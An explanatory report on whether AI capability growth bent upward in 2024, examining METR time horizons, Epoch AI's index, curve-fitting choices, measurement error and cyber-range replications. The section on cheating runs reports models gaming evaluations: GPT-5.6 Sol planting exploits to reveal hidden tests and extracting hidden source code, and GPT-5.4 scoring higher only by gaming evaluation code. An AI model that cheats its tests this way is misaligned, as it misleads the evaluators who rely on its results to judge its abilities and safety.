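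On WeirdML V2, by contrast, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't concentrated their recent training on such work. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

Three measures confirm the speed-up and one does not, but the three are not independent. The ECI and the mathematics index share benchmarks, and all three measures lean on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The reasoning split also has an advantage over the alternatives, because the researchers specified which models were reasoning models, a label that people invented only after those models had done well. Epoch AI also allowed the smooth curves to steepen but not to flatten, so the comparison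 could not have favoured an S-curve. The comparison does show that a forecaster who kept extending one straight line from 2023 would have done worse than one who allowed for a speed-up.

### Why the trend bent in 2024

Most explanations start with reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the public ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

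Using data back to December 2021, Epoch AI puts the ECI's break in April 2024, five months before anyone could use a reasoning model. The ECI's pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI puts the break in METR's horizons in October 2024, after which the pace was 40% faster.

The fitted break may come early because two joined lines can't show a jump. If reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, the fit would have to bend early to reach the higher scores. The second line is 7 points a year steeper than the first, so a jump of about 3 points in September would be enough to move the apparent break back to April. The 90% interval for o1-mini's ECI is 5 points wide, so nobody could rule out a jump of that size by looking at the graph.

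Reasoning models also combine several possible causes. Within the same few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, to let models produce long chains of intermediate text, and to spend more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI doesn't try to separate their effects.

If reinforcement learning caused the faster pace, that pace may not last. Suppose a company starts by using 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning. After two tenfold increases, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as all of the company's training did at the start, and a third would need a company many times larger. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better algorithms and the rest to compute, so a slower build-up of compute would also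 slow that growth. People who hold this view of reinforcement learning expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

The other possibility is that 2024 began a lasting faster trend, perhaps because companies keep finding new things to train in this way. The public ECI supports this so far. With data to September 2026, Epoch AI describes the rise as linear over two years. That period includes October 2025, when some users of indices that include unreleased models see a further bend. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week also shows no sign of a return to seven-month doublings. Neither fact refutes the prediction of a fade, because 2027 has not happened yet.

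A third explanation involves no break in the trend. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the trend may have been curving upward all along, because each doubling may need less new skill than the one before. A model that can do one-minute tasks may have to learn to use tools and recover from mistakes before it can do one-hour tasks, but someone who can run a two-month project already has most of the skills for a four-month one. If so, the curve only became visible in 2024, and it should keep getting steeper. The ECI has followed a straight line for two years, which is some evidence against this, at least on Epoch AI's scale.

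### Curves that keep steepening

METR's data can't show whether the trend is straight or curved. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) used TH1.1 to estimate task difficulty, model ability and the trend in ability together. It tried a straight trend in ability (exponential growth in the horizon), two that could steepen and one that levels off. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

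| Trend | 50% horizon of one month | 50% horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

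The brackets show 95% credible intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, which associates it with the automation of coding. The choice of curve moves the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by two and a half years, so it matters more the further one extrapolates.

Moss also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The estimated date barely differed from his starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. His straight trend has a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's 131 days. He points out that all these intervals are too narrow because he treated the human task times as exact.

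His main analysis starts with the models on TH1.1, so it excludes the years before 2023. When he added the earlier models, a visible kink appeared that none of the smooth curves followed well, which he takes as a reason to leave those models out. Leaving them out makes sense for a forecast, but it removes most of the pre-bend evidence needed to test whether the trend bent. A smooth curve fitted only to recent models also can't show whether the change was gradual.

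Kwa and colleagues chose not to fit a double exponential in 2025 because they had only 12 frontier models and a straight line already explained at least 96% of the variation. The double exponential includes the straight line as a special case, so it would have fitted at least as well whatever the true trend was.

### S-curves

An S-curve, or logistic curve, grows exponentially at first and then levels off. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the equation for a quantity A with growth rate k and ceiling K:

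dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The second term slows growth. When A is at 1% of the ceiling, it reduces the growth rate by 1%, which no one could detect in data with errors of a factor of two. At the inflection point, where A is half the ceiling, it reduces the growth rate by half. Data from the early part of the curve therefore contain little information about the second term, which is why *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, 2021) found that S-curves tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. A curve that steepens towards infinity has the opposite problem, since it may fit the data closely until some limit slows growth.

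*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data had already passed the inflection point. Its S-curve, fitted to the 15 frontier models on TH1 up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), has an inflection on 6 June 2025. Models released around that date had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, so the implied ceiling is about three and a half hours.

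Claude Opus 4.5 came out the same month as the last model in their data, and METR measured it at nearly five hours (289 minutes) on that suite. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours on TH1.1. Switching to TH1.1 raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11%, so the change of suite can't account for a gap that large.

The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes, and an error of 5 minutes is trivial for GPT-5 and 150 times the horizon of GPT-2. The result therefore depended on a handful of recent models. METR fits its line to logarithms, where a miss by a factor of two counts the same however long the horizon is, so its curve was bound to have larger errors in minutes.

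The paper's second model is more interesting because it includes a reason for the plateau. It multiplies the capability of the base model by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. As gains from the first technology slow, gains from the second take over, so the combined curve roughly resembles an exponential. Once both level off, growth stops unless somebody finds a third technology.

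The theorem behind this argument supports it less than it seems to. On a logarithmic axis, an S-curve or a product of several S-curves is steepest at the start and can only flatten. The theorem therefore describes growth that slows throughout, whereas METR's line steepened in 2024. The fitted model can match that upward bend only because it includes the reasoning factor for some AI models and not for others.

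This model agrees with METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. Extending the trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a seven-month doubling time, gives a horizon of about six hours by then. At its inflection point, the reasoning factor is halfway to its ceiling, so if the base model has levelled off, the horizon could at most roughly double again, to about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours by May, and press reports put GPT-6 Astra's at a working week in November. Both figures come from newer task suites, and Astra's is not a published estimate of the 50% horizon, but to match them the plateau would have to be several times higher than this fit implies.

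Ge and colleagues offered neither curve as a firm forecast. They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and that they tested both curves on the data used to fit them and gave their second model more free parameters than METR's. Their reading had some support when they wrote, since the TH1.1 horizon doubled only about every 158 days from o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November. Later models have ruled out the ceilings Ge and colleagues estimated. A higher ceiling remains possible, but the data can't reveal one until horizons get near it.

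### Whether the bend survives a change of axis

Every test so far is open to the objection that whether a line bends depends on the scale of the vertical axis, and nobody has shown which scale is right for AI capability. Plotted in hours, the horizon has curved upward since 2019, but on a logarithmic axis it is fairly straight until it bends in 2024. If each doubling beyond five minutes counted as 0.45 of a doubling below five minutes, a series whose doubling time fell from 196 to 89 days when the horizon reached five minutes would become straight. A suitable scale can straighten any rising series in this way. The ECI has the same problem, since the S-shape in its formula determines how far apart two scores are.

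A rescaling needs some justification, however, and there is a good one for the nearly flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's axis between 2 and 30 minutes, most of which the frontier crossed in 2024. We can test how much this range matters by leaving it out. Below it, the horizon went from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 1,125 days, a doubling time of 270 days. Above it, the horizon went from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, a doubling time of 113 days. Even if measurement error had added a whole doubling to the second climb, the true doubling time would be only 193 days. Two pairs of models from two editions of the suite are weak evidence, but the flat range doesn't seem to explain all of the speedup.

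Nguyen and Fithian also provide a measure of ability that isn't expressed in time. Their statistical model gives each AI a score that determines its odds of success on a task of given difficulty. Once shifted and rescaled to match, the scores track the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so a bend in one series would also appear in the other. Their corrected time horizons differ more from METR's, and some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes move outside METR's original 95% intervals. Because models cross the flat range so easily, part of the climb in 2024 should look more like a jump in level when plotted with the corrected horizons.

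If two groups of models rise through the same range of scores at different speeds, any rescaling of the axis stretches both rises equally and leaves the ratio of their speeds unchanged. Epoch AI's slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others don't allow this comparison, because the two groups don't overlap in the list of notable models that Ho and colleagues published. The strongest non-reasoning model on the list, GPT-4.5, has a capability of 2.09, and the weakest reasoning model, o1-mini, has 2.16. A scale that exaggerates distances above 2.1 could therefore produce the same two slopes without any change in the real pace. Non-reasoning models that scored well above o1-mini would make the comparison possible.

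## How measurement error can create or hide a bend

Measurement errors can also bend the trend line even if the real pace of progress hasn't changed. Whether an error can do this depends on whether it is the same for every model or grows with task length.

Suppose every human time in METR's suite is three times too long. GPT-4's horizon would really be 70 seconds rather than 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's would be 71 minutes rather than 214. The ratio between them would still be 61, and the doubling time would still be 148 days. On a logarithmic axis, the whole line would move down but keep its slope.

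Suppose METR's times are right up to one hour but increasingly too long above that, until at eight hours they are double what they should be. If the true horizon doubles every 196 days, it takes 588 days to go from one hour to eight. The graph would show it going from one hour to 16 in that time, which is four doublings of 147 days each, so the trend would appear to bend upward at one hour. If the error stayed at a factor of two for all longer tasks, the old slope would then return, and the lasting effect would be a line shifted up by a factor of two.

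Only a very large error could produce the whole bend of 2024 in this way. Over eighteen months, a doubling time of 89 days gives 6.2 doublings and one of 196 days gives 2.8. To make a steady 196-day trend look like an 89-day one, an error would have to inflate the last horizons by 3.4 doublings, or about tenfold, relative to the first.

### The ceiling of the suite

TH1.1 has few tasks left that are too hard for the newest models. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have put Claude Opus 4.6 at 8 or 20 hours instead of the 14.5 hours METR estimated at the time. The gap between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings.

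The full interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. It is lopsided, since the upper end is 5.5 times the corrected estimate of 12 hours, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower end. The tasks that the model passed limit how low its horizon can be, but almost nothing limits how high. On an ordinary benchmark, strong models bunch just below the maximum score, and progress seems to stop. At the ceiling of METR's suite, the estimates scatter instead, with more room for error above than below, and two or three high ones in a row would look like an upward bend.

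The ceiling can also hide a bend. METR publishes a horizon only when it considers the estimate reliable. This keeps some wildly inaccurate figures off the graph, but it may also leave out the strongest models, because they are the hardest to measure.

Wide intervals make it hard to see changes over short periods. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and is obviously more capable. The overlap somewhat exaggerates the problem, because all the models attempt largely the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy two-hour tasks, all their estimates rise.

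Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's 2025 paper, makes this point in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR. He writes that errors in comparisons between models are a bit smaller than the models' separate intervals suggest, but that it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

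### The shape of the fitted curve

METR's horizons also depend on the S-shaped curve that it fits to each model's passes and fails. Until 3 March 2026, the program that estimated each curve's horizon and slope mistakenly applied a penalty proportional to the square of the slope. Statisticians use such penalties, a technique called regularization, to keep a curve from fitting noise, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow.

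A shallower curve lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon and shortens a weak model's. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so its results on those tasks largely determine its curve. Suppose it passes 80% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is about five hours if the slope is 0.6, and 6.8 hours if the slope is 0.5. For a weak model, most of the tasks are longer than its horizon. If it passes 20% of one-minute tasks, the same change of slope shortens its horizon from 12 seconds to 9. In this example, the two models end up 0.9 doublings further apart, and the line between them becomes too steep.

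The real penalty was milder. Removing it lowered recent horizons by at most 20%, about a tenth of the error needed to produce the 2024 bend.

Alexander Barry, who explained the mistake for METR, also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The main reason is that METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when models occasionally fail them, the fit has to flatten the whole curve. To show this, Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

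The 80% series seemed to show a slowdown in 2025, which may be partly due to how METR fits its curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so Kwa warns that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR's 50% and 80% horizons on TH1 imply a slope of 0.62 for o3, 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.41 for Opus 4.5. The curves were becoming shallower, which held the 80% horizon down while the 50% horizon rose.

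If all models share one slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two grow at the same percentage rate. Barry found that the shared-slope version predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than any other version. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information, so there is little reason to trust a bend that appears only at 80%.

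### Runs in which the model cheated

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task rules out. This rule made a large difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. On one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

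| How cheating runs count | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Doubling time since Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | no growth |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | about 55 days |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – | about a month or less |

The last column starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and covers the roughly 140 days between that model's release and METR's report on Sol. The same runs could therefore indicate either a stall or the fastest growth on the graph.

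None of the three rules solves the problem. Counting the runs as failures underrates a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting them as successes may overrate it. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That is reasonable for a safety assessment, but the judgment can't be used as evidence about the trend because it is partly based on it.

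For GPT-5.4, which METR added to the graph in April 2026, the rule seems to have mattered less. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item, gives 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if the exploits count. If those figures are right, the ratio between the two estimates grew from about 2 to more than 20 in under three months.

Cheating can bend the trend line in either direction. If newer models cheat more and METR catches them, the standard rule counts those attempts as failures, which lowers the models' measured horizons and may hide an acceleration. Cheating that METR misses counts as success and may create a false acceleration. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so changing the wording could shift the points on the graph.

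### How long the tasks take people

An error in the human times affects every horizon, and Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers these times the graph's most serious weakness. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks. These recruits typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The 97 HCAST tasks in TH1 have 286 successful timed attempts, or about three per task. Witkin argues that three people from the same social network can't represent software engineers in general, let alone humans in general. METR also paid the recruits by the hour, at $50 to $100, so they earned more by working slowly.

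The bonuses for speed partly offset that incentive. According to Witkin, the fastest person on a task received a full hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on it. On a task that averaged four hours, the bonus was four hours' pay, far more than anyone could earn by stretching the work by an hour. But people who didn't expect to win had less reason to hurry.

In his note, Kwa accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, and that different conventions for human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. He cared most about consistency, because METR's main result is the long-run slope, not any particular model's horizon. If the contractors are slow by the same factor on short and long tasks, the slope is unaffected. Small samples matter less than Witkin suggests, at least for the trend, because Kwa,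 like ErnestScribbler, found that random errors in the human times barely change it.

Errors that depend on the length of the task are more worrying. METR uses only successful attempts to calculate a task's length. Contractors could give up on a task, and METR mostly stopped them at eight hours, according to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. If three people would need 3, 6 and 12 hours for a task, the geometric mean is six hours. But if the slowest has to stop at eight, only the other two count, and the recorded length is just over four hours. The cut-off hardly affects short tasks but makes long ones seem shorter than they are, which lowers the horizons of the newest models and could hide an acceleration. Kwa says METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but he agrees that counting them as evidence of a longer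 task would increase the measured lengths.

Estimated lengths, which METR uses for most of its longest tasks, could err in the other direction. Nobody completed the contributor's own task under timed conditions, so METR estimated its length mainly from the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if that number was higher. The contributor vouches for the figure but strongly distrusts such estimates in general. Any exaggeration would mostly affect long tasks, because most of the untimed tasks are long.

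Even estimates made in good faith are likely to be too long at the top of the range, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up there. Barry calculates that 80% of METR's estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a six-hour task could appear in the suite as a 20-hour task. Correcting for these errors lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by roughly 25 to 40%, although Barry can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. As a simpler check, he treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

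Barry found that the noise had no substantial effect on 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5. It could therefore raise the end of the trend line while barely changing the rest, which would look like a recent speed-up. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the measured horizon doubled about every 3.4 months. Using one of Barry's noise-adjusted figures for Opus 4.6, 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time is 5.5 months. Over the nearly three years from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the same adjustment lengthens the doubling time only from 4.5 months to 5.

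METR's staff have discussed this difference between long and short periods. Kwa argues that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that depends on length wouldn't affect the long-run doubling time much. A factor of 10,000 is 13 doublings, and a twofold error would account for one of them. But his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so METR could be misjudging how much the trend accelerated in 2025. The horizon rose by only 2.4 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, so a twofold error within that range would account for two-fifths of the rise.

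METR's human times also measure how long tasks take newcomers. In repairing METR's own code, contractors new to it were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers. A maintainer who reads a bug report may already know which file to open and which earlier change probably caused the fault. A newcomer first has to get the program running and learn how the code fits together. The blog post *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* adds that the models' performance on these repairs was consistent with METR's other results only when measured against the contractors' times.

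If maintainers were always ten times faster, every horizon measured in their time would be a tenth as long and the slope would be the same. But newcomers learn the code as they work, so the maintainers' advantage may shrink on longer projects. In that case, horizons measured in maintainers' time would have grown faster than METR's graph shows.

### Which tasks are in the suite

Barry considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical decision. The switch to TH1.1 made the trend since 2023 steeper, and much smaller changes to the task set can matter near the ceiling. If METR leaves out the 34 tasks that are public along with their solutions, the 50% horizon of most models moves by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that fall comes from a few RE-Bench problems, including one that Opus 4.6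 solved on every attempt and Opus 4.5 never solved.

Another of Witkin's criticisms is that models may have seen the answers in training. METR reported that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in TH1, and found that 11 of those had public solutions and another ten were public without solutions. He argues that if models memorise some answers, nobody can tell whether a success shows real ability. Memorisation would probably raise the scores of newer models more, because they had more chance to see the answers, so it could create an upward bend.

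METR's comparison is good evidence that this hasn't distorted most of the series. Opus 4.6 is the exception, but Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Barry suspects the model is just particularly good at optimisation, which those tasks test.

A company could also raise its model's horizon without seeing any answers. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, points out that the longest horizons stayed between one and four hours throughout 2025, a range in which METR has only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks are public, so a company could train its model on similar work, perhaps without meaning to affect the graph. With so few tasks, success on two or three more could noticeably steepen the line for that year.

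Witkin's other main objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. For example, few of them punish a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks for messiness on 16 such features, and none of the models in their 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result because those tasks are the most like real work.

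METR lists the same differences and agrees that models do worse on messier tasks. It also found that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. For example, its *Notes* report that maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written repairs that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software.

Tidy tasks make the horizon too long, but they change the slope only if models improve on tidy and messy work at different rates. Kwa gives a reason to expect different rates, which is that companies also train models on automatically graded tasks. METR would therefore need tasks more realistic than the companies' own to avoid any overestimate. He also admits that METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Both practices bias the graph towards showing fast progress, but nobody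 has measured how much either affects the slope.

### Whether the vertical axis means anything

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that METR took over its tasks but object to the graph's axis. They say that combining human time with a 50% success rate gives an arbitrary measure. If the axis makes no sense, nobody can use the graph to predict anything. The time people need to count words depends mostly on the length of the passage, while the time they need to answer a question depends on the reasoning involved, their knowledge and their tools. Marcus and Davis find it implausible that a model's success would follow such a mixture with any precision. They argue that GPT-4's horizon might be 30 seconds with one reasonable set of counting and question-answering tasks, and 20 minutes with another. They also ask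 where songwriting would go, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen took half a decade, on and off, over "Hallelujah".

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time experts took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. This defends using human time to measure the tasks in METR's suite, but not work in general, and Kwa concedes most of the wider criticism. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than for METR's software tasks, and he puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The relationship can fail even within software. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, didn't correlate with a model's success, and Kwa doesn't know why.

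Marcus and Davis's two values for GPT-4 differ by a factor of 40. If a different set of tasks changed every model's value by that factor, the slope would stay the same. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, which suggests that the slope depends less on the tasks than the level does. But the kind of task also changes along METR's axis, from single steps of a developer's work to research problems. If an hour of human work is easier for models in one collection of tasks than in another, the line will bend when the best models progress from one collection to the other.

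After METR published the result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar. He argued that the suite still had plenty of room at 80% and even more at 95%, and that unreliability remains the main problem with this kind of AI. Kwa agrees that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, and TH1.1 has only 228 in all. The 80% figure comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% one, so it isn't an independent check for a bend.

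Marcus also thinks much of the recent progress probably came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models. If he is right, part of the rise may be a one-time gain that will stop once all models make full use of them.

### What TH2 repaired

TH2 mainly fixes the ceiling effect. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, so METR can again test frontier models on work they may fail. The open-ended tasks partly address Witkin's complaint about tidiness, but they don't yield time horizons. Longer tasks also don't settle how to count cheating.

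The human times for the new tasks are still a problem because, according to Newsroom America, they are estimates. TH2 may therefore have replaced errors that scatter the newest dots with errors that push them all in the same direction. Timing people instead would be very expensive. At METR's minimum of $50 an hour, Lee calculates, a 160-hour attempt costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make one. Three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost $480,000.

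This matters most for a bend in 2026, when the frontier moved into the range where METR relies on estimates. The evidence for the 2024 bend is stronger, because up to late 2025 the frontier was at about five hours or less, where METR has timed people on most of the tasks. The choice of tasks could still have exaggerated that bend, but METR usually allows for this with a factor of two in each direction. Even if the first horizons were half what they should be and the last ones double, the combined error would be fourfold, much less than the tenfold error needed to produce the whole bend.

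## Graphs from other task suites

Several groups have repeated METR's method on new tasks, most often in cybersecurity, where a model either breaks into the test system or doesn't. If a bend also appears in their data, a mistake in METR's tasks, timing or software can't explain it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber horizons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes its "narrow" cyber suite, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. The tasks test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Cybersecurity experts did more than a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and AISI uses expert estimates of how long the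 rest take. The longest task takes 12 hours.

The post reports 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. AISI doesn't explain why it chose 80%. The choice didn't affect the doubling time in November 2025, which was 8 months at both 50% and 80%. But as on METR's graph, the 80% horizon stays within the range of task lengths for longer than the 50% horizon does.

Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's larger simulations allow up to 100 million, and models would probably still improve with more. The 2.5 million cap keeps old and new results comparable, and without it the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed cap lowers the newest points on the graph more than the older ones and probably makes the trend line too shallow. METR instead gave each model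 enough computing power for its performance to level off.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Its estimate in November 2025 had been 8 months. These figures come from estimates made at different times, not from the slopes of two parts of one graph. If both lines had started with o1-preview in September 2024, the horizon would have doubled 1.8 times by November and 3.6 times by February, nearly quadrupling in three months. Some of the difference may be noise, because AISI's earlier estimates used even fewer models. The February figure is steadier, since leaving out any single model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons since o1-preview.

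Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then far above both of AISI's trend lines. At the 4.7-month rate, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token cap.

Six tasks are enough to show that these models were above the trend, but not by how much. If a model could solve only half of all such tasks, the chance that it could solve all of a random six is under 2%. If it could solve 80% of them, the chance is about one in four. AISI therefore gives both models very wide upper error bars. It also says it is too early to tell whether they are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend, and two models from the same spring are too close together in time to settle that.

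The height of the last dot also depends on which version of a model the testers receive. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and then a later one with the same name, and the later version did better on cyber tasks.

### Simulated networks since April 2026

AISI used its narrow tasks again in July 2026, with the same token cap, but this time reported success rates. It found that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. Such a lag can be measured without knowing how long the tasks take people, but it compares two groups of companies and doesn't measure how fast the frontier is advancing.

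The institute's other results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8, according to an AISI paper. The best single run reached 22 steps. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. Its later version finished it in six of ten attempts and solved AISI's second range in three of ten.

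AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, from earlier in the year, never solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a rapid advance since April.

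AISI's language had become firmer since May. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow down. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the institute had raised its forecasts throughout the year and progress still exceeded them. If forecasters who know the trend keep underestimating the next result, progress is probably faster than the trend, unless they misjudged how hard the range was.

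AISI misjudged one part of its cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's defences, and nobody was watching the network for intruders.

Ranges can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model must get every one right. At 90% reliability per step, it finishes 3% of its attempts, and at 99% it finishes 72%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours of machine time, but nobody has timed a person on the range, so the result can't be put on a time-horizon graph.

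### Other replications in cybersecurity

The earliest of these replications, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), was one person's learning project. Peters applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks, with estimated human times from half a second to 25 hours. Over about five years of model releases, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, and the best models had a horizon of six minutes.

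At about that time, METR put OpenAI's o3 at 94 minutes on software tasks, about 16 times higher. Part of the gap may come from the human times. Many of Peters's tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams race to break into practice systems, and he mainly used the fastest team's time as his reference. In a discussion of the post, Peters agreed that this could have lowered the figure significantly. His follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), lists other weaknesses, including that each model had only one attempt at each task and that he had relied on AI to help estimate the human times.

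The firm Lyptus Research later ran a more careful version with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that it found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with two million tokens per task. A larger token budget alone raised one estimate from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate.

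Lyptus's two figures are the closest thing to independent evidence of the 2024 bend, because its data cover years before and after it. AISI's 4.7-month line starts in late 2024, too late to show the bend. Lyptus's 9.8-month doubling time includes the fast recent years, so progress before 2024 must have been even slower than that.

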